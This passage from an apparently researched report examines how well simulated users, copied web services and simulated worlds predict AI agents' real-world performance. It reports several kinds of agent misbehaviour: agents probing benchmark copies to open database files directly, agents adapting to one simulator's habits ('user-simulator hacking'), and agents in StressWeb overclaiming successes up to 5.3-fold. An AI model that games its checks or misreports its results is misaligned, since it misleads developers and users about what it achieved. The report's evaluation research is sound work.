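The fifth score compares the agent's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, calculated the difference between the two rates in each band, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. An average difference of 10 percentage points gives a score of 90. The sixth score measures how closely a model's ratings of the conversations match people's ratings.

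The table shows some of the results. Its first row compares the groups of people with one another, which indicates how well a perfect simulator could be expected to do.

| Customer | Writing style | Difference in success, in points | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
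| Qwen3-235B | 60.8 | 11.7 | 71.1 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 14.0 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all 31 models, well below the human level. But GPT-4o, which wrote very unlike a customer, gave success rates almost as close to the human ones as a second group of people did. A simulator can be about as hard to serve as a person without sounding like one, so a developer who wants an accurate success rate should look at the success-rate score separately, as Zhou and colleagues also advise. The behavioural scores mostly compare averages, so a simulator whose customers were all mildly polite could appear to match a population in which half the people are curt and half are effusive.

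The study does not show whether simulated customers would also rank agents in the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues repeated the simulations with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the ranking of five simulators by realism stayed much the same. But people talked only to the GPT-5.2 agent, so there is no human ranking of agents to compare with the simulated one.

### When the reward and the customer disagree

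After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed the task. They were at least as likely to say it had when the agent failed the automatic database check as when it passed. They considered 70.6% of the conversations where the agent failed the check (reward 0) successful, and 33% of those where it passed (reward 1) unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Flaws in the reward cause some of this. An agent gets the reward only if it reaches one specific final state, although a customer may be happy with another solution, and a later audit found errors in the tasks and checks in this version of tau-bench. The reward is also 1 whether an agent completes a request or correctly refuses one that the rules forbid.

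The customer can also be wrong, because somebody who reads that a refund has gone through usually believes it, even if the agent refunded the wrong item. The study's chat window showed traces of the agent's actions, but a participant would have had to read them closely to notice such a mistake. The database check and the customer's verdict measure different things, and an agent needs to do well on both to be fit for deployment.

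Language models were poor at estimating users' ratings. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations that the participants had rated. On a three-point question about whether the agent felt human-like, its average was 1.11 points higher than theirs, more than half the scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so lowering all its ratings would not correct them. StrongDM's satisfaction score also depends on a language model's estimate of users' judgments, although its judge assesses different software and may make different errors.

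### Hard tasks, moderate tasks and different speakers

An average can look accurate because errors in opposite directions cancel. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) checked for such errors in *Lost in Simulation*, using 18 of tau-bench's shop tasks. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer, and chose three tasks at each success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in four tasks each.

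Over the 18 tasks, the agent's success rate was 50% in simulation, by design, and 45.2% with American participants, only about 5 points lower. But it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and with 39.0% on tasks where its simulated rate was 60%. The average absolute difference across the six levels of simulated success was 15.1 points.

The result for the hardest tasks may be partly due to how Seshadri and colleagues chose them. If an agent succeeds on a task 30% of the time, it has about a 17% chance of failing five times in a row (0.7⁵). The tasks chosen because they scored zero will therefore include some on which the agent was unlucky, and it would do better on those on a second try even with the same simulated customer. The levels were also unstable, as 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level when the researchers asked the simulated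 customer to be less polite and ran everything again.

Bad luck explains the moderate tasks less well, since a simulated success rate of 60% could as easily be too low as too high. But the result for these tasks comes from three tasks and 15 simulated runs, so the simulated rate has a standard error of about 13 points. New runs with the original simulator, used only for the comparison, would have shown how much of the pattern was due to chance. Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this problem by averaging each task's difficulty over all their simulators.

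Seshadri and colleagues also found large differences between groups of Americans. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of White participants who described their everyday English as mostly Standard American, and with 39.4% of Black participants who described theirs as mostly African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after they adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over it was 19 percentage points, although this age group included only 22 of the Black participants. Differences between the four countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

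The simulated average of 50% was about right for one group and 11 points too high for the other. Because the researchers recruited by race and dialect together, they can't say how much of the difference came from the wording of the messages. A company that tested only with the simulator would not have found the difference.

Both studies found that simulated customers are too polite. Seshadri and colleagues counted polite expressions in 39% of simulated messages and 20% of human ones. Both also found that the choice of simulator matters. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In both studies, people were on average somewhat harder to serve than simulated customers.

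The two studies agree less about the size of the error. With GPT-4o as the customer, the average difference across difficulty levels was 9.6 points in one study and 15.1 in the other. The agents, tasks and participants all differed, and only Zhou and colleagues measured how far two groups of people differ. The conversations also began differently. Seshadri and colleagues told their participants to start by giving an email address, which avoided the identification problems that slowed the person returning the air purifier.

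### Training an assistant against simulated users

When developers train an agent on simulated conversations, an unrealistic simulated user can change the agent's behaviour as well as its score. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of one assistant the same way and varying only the simulated user.

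The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion weights. Each simulator used a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and received a goal such as rewriting a text more concisely. The assistant received only the conversation, which lasted up to five turns. Two language models that had received the goal then scored the whole conversation to provide the reward.

The simplest simulator was a role-player, a model told to act as a human user. A second started with a real person's first message and generated the rest. A third played a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user. For the fourth, called the fitted simulator here, Suh and colleagues trained the model to predict what people had written in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models.

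A study with 283 people on Prolific tested the results. Each participant chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult, and worked on it for at least five turns with two anonymous assistants side by side. At every turn the participant picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

The assistant trained against the role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained original (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so the training produced no improvement that people could detect. The assistant trained against the fitted simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the original (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% of those with the one trained against the role-player (53.4% to 61.1%). Participants often described its replies as more personal and more attentive to the conversation, though some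 found them too long.

This result is stronger evidence about surrogate world optimisation than an inflated test score. The developer of the assistant trained with the role-player would have seen the reward rise throughout training, then released an assistant that people liked no better than the untrained one. Training with the fitted simulator did improve the assistant, but only modestly, since people still preferred the untrained one in about 42% of comparisons.

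Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulators that were not used in its training. The table gives the average score out of 100 from the language-model judges.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained against the role-player | Trained against the fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fitted simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

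The second fitted simulator learned from later conversations with different chat models, and no assistant trained against it.

With the role-player as the user, both trained assistants are 20 points ahead of the original and practically equal. With either fitted simulator, they are about 10 points apart, in the order that people preferred. Testing with a different simulator would therefore have revealed the problem to the developer but understated its size, because even with the fitted simulators, the assistant trained with the role-player is 12 points ahead of the original. Part of that false gain may come from the judges, which were language models in every row.

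Suh and colleagues compared the fitted simulator's assistant with the assistant trained on real opening messages. When the fitted simulator played the user, its assistant's lead grew as the conversation went on, but when the role-player played the user, the lead stayed about the same. They suggest this is because the role-player always gives tidy, cooperative follow-ups, so its assistant never practises recovering from a confusing reply.

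Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. Let δ measure how far the simulator's distribution of replies is from real users' at each turn, let H be the number of turns, and let R be the largest reward available in one turn. For a fixed agent, the gap between its simulated and real totals is then at most

R × δ × H(H + 1) ÷ 2

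An unrealistic reply affects its own turn and every later one, so the limit grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, H. The limit is 15Rδ for 5 turns and 210Rδ for 20. Real gaps may be far smaller, because a conversation can recover from an odd reply. Wang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that proposes a bad edit to a document. A person would reject the edit, but an overly agreeable simulator accepts and praises it, so the assistant learns to make more bad edits.

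### How an agent comes to depend on its simulator

An agent can go further and adapt to one simulator's habits. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, call this user-simulator hacking, a form of the model exploitation described earlier. They trained two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights as customer-service agents. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer for both, but at different temperatures, which control how random a model's wording is. At 0.1 the customer nearly always chose its most likely words, and at 1.0 its replies varied more.

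The agent trained with the predictable customer earned a higher reward in training and learned faster. The researchers then tested both agents on a successor to tau-bench, with another model, GPT-4.1, playing the customer. On the shop tasks, the first agent's score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other agent's score held steady or kept rising, and eventually became the higher of the two. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in the test, the first agent's score did not fall. A developer who tested only with the training simulator would have kept training past the best version.

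A database check determined the reward in this experiment, so the simulated customer could not raise the score directly. But it knew the private instruction and could help the agent through what it said. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints from the customer. The score curves can't confirm this, but they are evidence against the simpler explanation that the predictable customer merely provided too little variety. In that case, the agent's score with GPT-4.1 should have levelled off early. Instead, it fell after its peak, which suggests that further training replaced useful general habits with ones suited to a single simulator.

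No people took part in this test, so it shows poor transfer from one simulator to another. It also affects how to read *LOGIGEN*'s main result, its best agent's 79.5% success rate. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both the training and the testing of that agent, while GPT-4.1 played the customer in the tests of several rival agents. The training used the more random setting, which had held up better, but a score with a simulated customer the agent had not trained with would have been more convincing.

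### MIMESIS and its nine test users

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Meta, is the most recent attempt to build a better simulator. The team trained a model with 9 billion weights in three stages to play the user. The model first learned to predict what people wrote in real conversations. The team then trained it on conversations in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, the team rewarded it for showing 13 awkward habits at suitable moments, such as gradually changing a requirement or refusing to clarify a request.

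They then trained one copy of an agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS, and tested both in eight environments. Nine other models took turns as the test user: five general-purpose models and four purpose-built simulators. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and raised the average score from 26.1 to 29.5.

Nine different models agreed, so the improvement probably does not depend on one test simulator's quirks. But every test user was a language model. In Suh and colleagues' study, the fitted simulators showed a 12-point gain for one assistant that people did not notice. A gain of 3.4 points across simulated users could therefore correspond to a larger improvement for people, a smaller one or none. A trial like Suh and colleagues', with people choosing between the two agents, would show which.

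Phan and colleagues report that an agent on tau-bench succeeded with 63.6% of real users but with 82% to 84% of users simulated by three leading general-purpose models. With every purpose-built simulator, the agent's success rate was within 10.3 points of its rate with real users. However, they describe the agent as GPT-5.5, while 63.6% is the rate that Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If the people spoke to the older agent and the simulators to the newer one, part of the gap is due to the better agent. The 63.6% figure would then also be too low a target for judging the simulators' accuracy.

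### Which remedies help

Changing the simulator's prompt is the easiest remedy, but its results are mixed. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and frustration became rarer despite the instruction. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average difference in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

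Prompts that name a group can have equally inconsistent effects. Seshadri and colleagues gave simulated customers a typical first name and a city from each country. This reduced the average difference from human results by 7.9 points for Indian participants but increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyans. A developer would have needed the human data to know which prompt to keep.

Persona prompts did better in Suh and colleagues' training experiment. On WildBench, a test in which language models judge replies to real users' requests, the assistant trained against personas beat the untrained one in 61.3% of comparisons. The assistant trained against the plain role-player won 55.4%, and the one trained against the fitted simulator won 68.4%. But people never tested the persona-trained assistant, and WildBench takes its requests from the same collection of conversations used to fit the simulator,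 which may favour the assistant trained against that simulator.

When Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the persona simulator with newer ones, including one more than twice as large, the resulting assistants were not significantly better. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic users. Developers train these models to be clear and helpful, so better training may make them even less like a distracted customer. Size did help when the simulator was trained on human messages. The assistant trained against a 32-billion-parameter version of that simulator beat the one trained against the 14-billion version in 56.8% of comparisons on WildBench.

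Fitting the simulator to human messages is the best supported of these remedies, because only it produced an assistant that people preferred. But a simulator fitted to one kind of conversation may fail in another. UserLM-8B also learned from the users in WildChat, but it was among the less realistic simulated customers on tau-bench. It sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues think that such small specialised models have trouble following tau-bench's detailed instructions, which would explain why agents succeeded less often with them than with people. Simulating a user who wants help with an essay requires much less skill at following instructions. A company that wants a realistic simulated customer probably has to collect conversations with its own customers.

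Testing with several simulators is inexpensive and detected the problem in both training experiments where the simulator was too easy. It works best when the simulators have different faults. Most of the general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues tested made the agent look better than it did with people, so averaging their results would leave most of the error. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to check that the ranking of agents holds.

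### Paid participants as stand-ins for users

The human results in these studies also only approximate how real customers behave. Participants recruited on Prolific play customers with invented requests, such as returning an air purifier. They must remember somebody else's wishes from a written instruction, and they may misread it or forget a condition. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They traced 62% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40% of those with simulated users. They see this as the ambiguity and misunderstanding that people naturally bring. Some of it must also come from acting, since real customers seldom forget which item they wanted to exchange.

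Other features of the studies make the participants easier to serve than customers. They are paid, so they have a reason to finish a conversation that an annoyed customer would abandon. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to screen the conversations and kept only those in which the participant had played the role well. In a check on 51 conversations, the model rejected 15, including 6 that one of the researchers would have accepted. Screening would be especially likely to remove people who ignore instructions or give up early, but a deployed agent has to deal with them. Some features of the studies therefore raise the success rate and others lower it, so the rate with real customers could be above or below 63.6%.

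Suh and colleagues reduced the problem by letting participants choose a topic they knew and answer questions about their intended audience before they started. These participants were closer to ordinary users but did only writing tasks. On WildBench, the fitted simulator's assistant had its largest advantage over the role-player's in creative writing, and the two did not clearly differ in mathematics or coding. A trial with programmers might therefore have found a smaller benefit than the 58.1% suggests.

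Their assistant was also far smaller than the models that companies deploy. A larger model may already handle vague or impatient users well, so training with polite ones may harm its performance less. It may also learn faster how to make a particular simulator concede. No experiment in this section trained a leading model with simulated users and then tested it with people.

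## Audits of copied websites and services

Even a perfectly realistic simulated customer cannot show how an agent will handle a live service. Researchers can compare a copy of Gmail or Slack with the original, request by request. They cannot do this for tau-bench, because its shop and airline are invented and their databases have no original.

### What a copy has to reproduce

Suppose an agent shares a file with a colleague through an online storage service. The agent sends a request to an endpoint, an address that accepts one kind of request. The service checks who is asking, whether that account may share the file, and whether it has sent too many requests recently. It then either updates its records and sends a reply, or returns an error code that gives the reason for refusing. The colleague may not see the file until a little later. A copy of the service needs to reproduce each of these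 steps. It also needs a reset so that every run can start from the same records.

| Part | What the copy must do | A tempting shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | Accept the same requests and reply in the same form | Include only the endpoints that the planned tasks use |
| Stored state | Remember each change, so that later replies reflect it | Return fixed replies |
| Error codes | Refuse the same requests for the same reasons | Accept anything that looks about right |
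| Login and permissions | Limit what each account can see and change | Give the agent one account that may do everything |
| Delays | Let some changes appear late | Apply every change at once |
| Rate limits | Refuse requests that come too fast | Set no limit |
| Reset | Restore exactly the same records | Refill the database with new random data |

Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built copies of Gmail, Slack, and Google Calendar, Docs and Drive for *CLAWSBENCH*. Each copy is a separate program with its own small database. Their software saves a snapshot of the databases before each of 44 tasks. After the task, a program checks the final state of the databases, as in tau-bench, for example to see whether an email went to the right person.

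This design also puts the databases on the machine where the agent works, so the agent can try to open them directly, which it could not do with a live service. Some agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the copies' addresses and tried to open a database file. File permissions stopped them, and no such attempt succeeded in 7,224 trials. With weaker protection, an agent might have edited the records and earned a high score without using the service.

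### Checking a copy against the original

StrongDM's rule is to compare each twin with the live service until no more differences turn up, but it gives no figures for these comparisons. The strength of this evidence depends on how many requests the team compared. If a team compares 300 requests, chosen at random from those its software will send, and finds no difference, it can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of requests would get a different answer from the twin. At that 1% rate, if the differences are scattered at random, an agent that sends 50 requests per task would meet at least one in about 40% of its tasks.

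The ClawsBench audit is easier to assess because Li and colleagues published their counts. In March 2026 they recorded 169 pairs of requests and responses from real accounts, then compared the copies' responses with the recorded ones. They checked which fields appeared, the fields' value types, the format of empty results, and the side effects of changes. They also wrote 328 automated tests to catch differences that reappeared.

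They found 11 recurring kinds of bug. The table describes seven of them and gives an invented example of what each could do to an agent.

| Bug in the copy | What could happen | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| It returns the whole record after a change, but the real service returns only a few fields | The agent confirms its change from the reply and never learns to look the record up | Too high |
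| It gives a field an empty value where the real service leaves the field out | A script that reads the field works on the copy and crashes on the real service | Too high |
| Its lists contain every detail of every item, but the real lists are brief | The agent reads 50 messages with one request instead of 51 | Too high |
| An empty result has a different form | A script written for one form crashes on the other | Too high if the agent learned the copy's form, too low if it already knew the real one |
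| A record that always exists in the real service is missing | The agent cannot post to a default channel | Too low |
| A total stays fixed that the real service would recalculate | The agent reads every message, still sees "12 unread" and starts again | Too low for agents that check their work |
| A change has the wrong side effects | Removing someone from a folder also removes their separate access to a file in it | Too high for agents that stop after the first step |

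The top row shows the most common kind of bug. Li and colleagues fixed all 11 kinds before scoring any agents, so the last column is inferred from how each bug works rather than measured.

They also logged 65 quirks, which are surprising behaviours of the real services: 16 for Docs, 15 for Slack, 13 for Calendar, 12 for Gmail and 9 for Drive. Builders can include the quirks they know about in the copy, but each one they miss becomes another error, which could raise or lower the score, as in the table. Docs had the most quirks even though its interface has only three methods (kinds of request), so a service with few methods isn't necessarily easy to copy.

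The audit has gaps. The copies support 189 of the 248 methods in the real interfaces, including all 38 of Calendar's but only 45 of Slack's 83. A sensible call to one of the missing methods will fail on the copy but succeed on the real service. The Gmail copy has 62 methods, but the team made only 33 Gmail recordings, so at least 29 of those methods have no recording to be checked against. The comparison also did not cover timing, so the identity twin in the access-removal example could pass every such check despite updating instantly.

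Li and colleagues left two known differences in place. The Calendar copy always includes two fields that Google sometimes omits, and the Docs copy handles comments and permissions itself, whereas Google handles them through Drive. No scoring program depends on the Calendar fields, so that difference doesn't affect comparisons of agents on the benchmark. But an agent trained on the Docs copy could learn to send comments to an address that Google doesn't use.

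This study checked the copies against the real services but tested the agents only on the copies. With full instructions, the agents completed 39% to 64% of the ordinary tasks, but their completion rates on real accounts are unknown.

### Is a matching interface enough?

In *ClawEnvKit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) present a system that writes test environments from a short description. They used it to make 1,040 environments with copies of services, which they call mock services, and they argue that these are a sufficient proxy for the real ones. Their main reason is that a mock service has the same interface as the real one. To send an email through either, an agent must choose the right tool, fill in the parameters, deal with errors and fit the step into a longer plan. In their view, these skills depend on the interface rather than the software behind it.

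This is a good argument for testing those skills, but not for predicting success in deployment. The identity twin and its live service have identical interfaces, but the access-removal tool works properly only on the twin.

The premise is also doubtful for some of these copies. When the library lacks a service, a language model is instructed to design a simplified server with four to seven endpoints. The real services in ClawsBench, apart from Docs, have 38 to 83 methods each.

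The ClawEnvKit team also inspected 52 runs in which an agent had made at least ten tool calls but scored below 0.4, and found none in which the grader had rejected a valid solution. In 43 of the 52 runs, the agent had used a wrong parameter name. But inspecting low-scoring runs cannot reveal undeserved high scores, which are the greater worry when developers select for the score. And a parameter name that the copy rejects is an error in deployment only if the real service would reject it too.

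The other evidence is that agents scored about the same on the full set of 1,040 tasks as on a smaller set of 104. Both sets use the same copies, so the scores would still agree even if the copies were flawed. The scores also agree less closely than the team's claim of a difference under 2% suggests. MiniMax M2.5, for instance, scored 43.6 on the large set and 51.4 on the small one, although the neighbouring row suggests that somebody may have swapped two results.

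ClawEnvKit does disturb its copies. On a quarter of requests, the copy returns a "too many requests" error, a server error, or a correct reply after two to four seconds. These disturbances make the copy less tidy without making it behave much like a live service:

- The "too many requests" errors come at random, however fast or slowly the agent works. Retrying at once therefore usually succeeds, and waiting only uses up the time limit. On a live service with a real limit, an immediate retry is likely to meet the same refusal.
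- The delay holds back the reply and not the effect of the request, so it would not teach an agent to check that a change has taken place.

Every model and every harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) averaged a 100% recovery score, so the injected errors did not distinguish the agents either.

The team concedes that its copies leave out login procedures and changes to the real services, but holds that neither affects the core skills. Whether leaving out logins matters depends on the product. If separate software obtains and renews the agent's access, the omission may do no harm. If the agent has to notice halfway through a task that its access has expired, it gets credit it hasn't earned when tested on a copy where access never expires.

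Elsewhere in the same paper, the team says the use of mock services is the most significant gap between its system and deployment. It warns that an agent may fail on real services "if it has learned to exploit the predictability of mock responses". This is consistent with the claim of sufficiency only if that claim is read narrowly, to mean that a mock service can show whether an agent can operate an interface but not how often it will succeed with the real service.

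### Successive versions of the same site

A copied website may stop matching the original within months. Ishmam and Marino (2026) studied such changes under controlled conditions in *TIMEWARP* by building an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. They used archived pages to help imitate designs from different eras of the web, and version 6 mostly has a plain, minimal design. Every version has the same content and the same 231 goals, which gives 1,386 tasks in total. An agent might have to find a search box at the bottom of an old page or close an advertisement on a modern one.

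They trained small open models to imitate successful runs by a teacher agent, then tested them on goals not included in the training. The table gives the percentage of tasks that one of these models, Qwen-3 4B, completed on each version.

| Training | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
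| Version 5 only | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on version 1 alone raised the agent's score by one point on that version, which could easily be chance with about 100 test goals, and lowered it by nine points on version 5. A developer who tested only on version 1 would have seen a slight improvement and missed the drop. Training on five versions raised the agent's scores on all five, and also on version 6, which it had never seen. But five versions also supplied about five times as many examples, so the improvement may not be due entirely to variety.

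The pattern varied by model. Llama-3.1 8B completed almost no tasks before training. Training on version 1 raised its completion rate to 18.1% on that version and 7.1% on version 5, so it improved everywhere, though less on the more distant design. A "thinking" variant of Qwen-3 4B dropped from 29.1% to 14.6% even on the version it had trained on, so a change of version cannot explain that drop.

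The format in which an agent receives a page also affects how many tasks it completes. An untrained vision model that worked from screenshots with labelled elements completed between 2.6% and 21.4% of tasks, depending on the version. The same model did better, and varied much less, when it worked from a text outline of the page (19.4% to 27.5%). People completed about 97% of tasks on every version.

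All of the sites in these comparisons were recreations. Ishmam and Marino also tested transfer on WebArena-Lite, a reduced form of the WebArena benchmark, which uses self-hosted sites rather than live ones. Agents that had imitated the teacher's reasoning and plans again did better than agents that had imitated only its actions. The models are also far smaller than today's leading ones, and a redesign that spans decades of web history is a harsher change than most services make in a year.

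### Controlled disturbances

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated ten websites with 149 tasks for *StressWeb*. They disturbed how the sites worked but kept the content and tasks fixed, and ran eight models under seven conditions. An agent's score is the share of checkpoints it passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly.

| Condition | What changes | Average score |
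|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 53.9% |
| Noisy page code | Hidden, duplicated or broken-up elements | 49.8% |
| Failed actions | Clicks and typing sometimes have no effect | 46.1% |
| Disordered layout | Elements move, rotate or change size | 45.8% |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43.0% |
| Double-click, with notice | Some buttons need two clicks, and the page says so | 31.3% |
| Double-click, no notice | The same, but the agent must work it out | 26.2% |

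The double-click results matter most for service copies, because the page looks normal and only the effect of an action has changed. Agents often kept using the usual single click. They also judged their own work badly, in the worst case claiming 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved, so more than four in five of those claims were false. A satisfaction judge that relied on the agents' closing messages would have approved those runs.

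The step limit may explain part of the loss. Each run ended after 100 steps, and the models used 82 to 98 steps on average when double-clicking was required but not announced. Some agents might have found the rule with more steps. The computer science students in the human comparison reached 100% in every condition, in about 7 to 10 steps.

The disturbances also changed the models' ranking somewhat. GPT-5.2 scored half a point higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on the clean sites but ten points lower with announced double-clicking. The rank correlation between those two conditions is 0.79, so the clean scores still predicted the overall ranking fairly well, though they were a poor guide for choosing between models with similar scores.

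Bai and colleagues wrote the tasks first and then generated websites to support them. Every task therefore has a working path from start to finish, which real sites don't guarantee, so the clean condition is probably too easy. The researchers also chose how strong to make the disturbances. For example, they made clicks and other actions fail 35% of the time. They did not test agents on live sites, so their results show which changes hurt agents most but not how far scores would fall in deployment.

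### Training on copies and testing elsewhere

Agents can still learn transferable skills from imperfect copies. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had a coding agent rebuild 149 real websites from screenshots. Each site took 84 minutes and cost $3.60 on average. The coding agent also produced about 7,400 tasks, with programs that check the results against each site's database.

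Four graduate students tested a sample of the copies. Navigation and forms always worked, login worked in 95% of checks, and search worked in 81%. The search figure measures whether the copy's search function works, not whether it returns the results the original would. The coding agent could not have learned how the original searches from a screenshot. The checking programs gave the correct result on only 76% of tasks. Their errors most often occurred because a reset refilled the database with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched.

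The researchers nevertheless trained agents on 97 of the copies, keeping only the attempts that passed the checks, and tested them on WebArena-Lite. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 7.9% to 13.9%, and a small Llama model gained 9.1 points. Training Qwen3-4B on two existing collections of web tasks had lowered its score. The improvement varied by site, with success rising from 6.7% to 20.0% on the content-management site but falling from 13.9% to 12.5% on GitLab, a site for managing code.

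WebArena-Lite also uses copied websites, so these numbers show transfer from one set of copies to another. Chae and colleagues also used Mind2Web-Online, which Ishmam and Marino classify as running on the real internet, and report that the training carried over there too. This makes their study closer to deployment than the others in this group, although researchers set the tasks and no customer depended on the outcome.

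In *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) replaced working websites with a language model that generates each page as the agent acts. If the agent searches a shop for sneakers, the model writes a one-line summary of the next page, then a description of its contents, then a structured page with a position for every element. Fixed rules handle predictable actions such as scrolling.

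Agents trained on these invented pages performed well on WebArena and on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone apps. Wang, Yin and colleagues report that these agents did better than agents trained by the same procedure on the benchmarks' own environments, and coped better with altered pages. Although both tests were again benchmarks, the result is evidence against the idea that a training world must closely match its target. An agent that has practised in many invented shops can't rely on the details of any one, so it matters less that those details differ from a real shop's. Chae and colleagues likewise found that agents improved as the number of recreated sites grew.

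Varying the copies helps an agent handle features that differ from site to site, such as the position of a search box, but does much less to correct an error that all the copies share. If every invented page loads instantly and every change takes effect immediately, an agent trained on a thousand of them will still learn not to expect delays.

### Too easy, too hard, or favouring the wrong behaviour

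Errors in a copy can affect a developer's decisions in different ways. In an invented example, a service refuses a request because it has received too many. One agent retries at once and the other waits. The table gives their success rates on the copy, then on the live service in three cases.

| | Retries at once | Waits |
|---|---|---|
| On the copy | 90% | 86% |
| Live, if the copy is too easy | 80% | 76% |
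| Live, if the copy is too hard | 95% | 91% |
| Live, if the copy favours the wrong behaviour | 65% | 84% |

If the copy is too easy or too hard, the developer still chooses the right agent but may misjudge when to release it. If access never expires in the copy, for example, the developer may release the agent too soon. If the copy lacks some of the real service's methods, the developer may hold back a product that is ready, and further training may teach the agent awkward workarounds for a problem that real users don't have.

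In the last case, the copy produces errors at random, as in ClawEnvKit, while the live service enforces a real limit. The developer picks the agent that is 19 points worse for users, and training on the copy would give the other agent no reason to keep waiting. Adding more random errors to the copy would not help, because they would reward the same habit.

One bug can belong to more than one of these groups. A copy that returns the whole record after every change makes tasks easier for all agents, but it also removes the advantage of an agent that looks up the record to check its work. Errors can also cancel out, so a copy with missing methods and logins that never expire might give the correct average success rate and still rank two agents wrongly. Recorded requests and responses are enough to find many of these errors, but sorting them into groups requires running agents with different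 habits on the same tasks, both on the copy and on a live test account.

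## Trials in games, robots and vehicles

Most studies of copied services tested agents only on the copies. Robotics researchers, however, have compared simulation with reality for thirty years, because they can load the same control program into a simulated robot and a physical one. The outcome is also fairly easy to judge, for example by whether the robot reaches its goal or hits a wall. Experiments from before 2025 showed what goes wrong and how to measure it, and researchers now apply the same measures to much more realistic simulators.

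### Too little noise and too much

Roboticists use the term "reality gap" for the difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and in the real world. In the early 1990s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought it nearly certain that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail on real ones, because real sensors give imprecise and sometimes wrong readings.

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested this with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. They built a simulation from measurements of its motors and sensors, and inside it they evolved small neural networks to control the robot. In each run, a computer scored the networks, combined and altered the better ones, and scored the results again. The two tasks were to cover ground without hitting obstacles and to drive towards a lamp.

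They also varied the noise, the random variation in simulated sensor readings and movements. After five runs at each noise level, they loaded the evolved programs onto the real robot and gave its behaviour a mark out of 10 for how closely it matched the simulation. The table gives the average marks.

| Noise in the simulation | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
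| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

One program that evolved without noise turned exactly 90 degrees at every wall and circled the simulated room indefinitely. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this circuit and hit objects on the side where its program ignored the sensors.

Too much simulated noise caused a less obvious failure. One light-seeking program used a sensor on each side to drive the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, both readings were too weak to move it forwards. In the simulation, random noise raised both readings together often enough to carry the robot to the lamp. The real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall behind it. Adding randomness to a simulation is not always safe, because a program can come to depend on the randomness too.

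The marks are only rough evidence, because Jakobi and colleagues awarded them subjectively and that one jittering robot lowered the double-noise average for light seeking from 6.3 to 5.4. They also point out that the Khepera was much easier to simulate than most robots.

### An agent that stopped the fireballs

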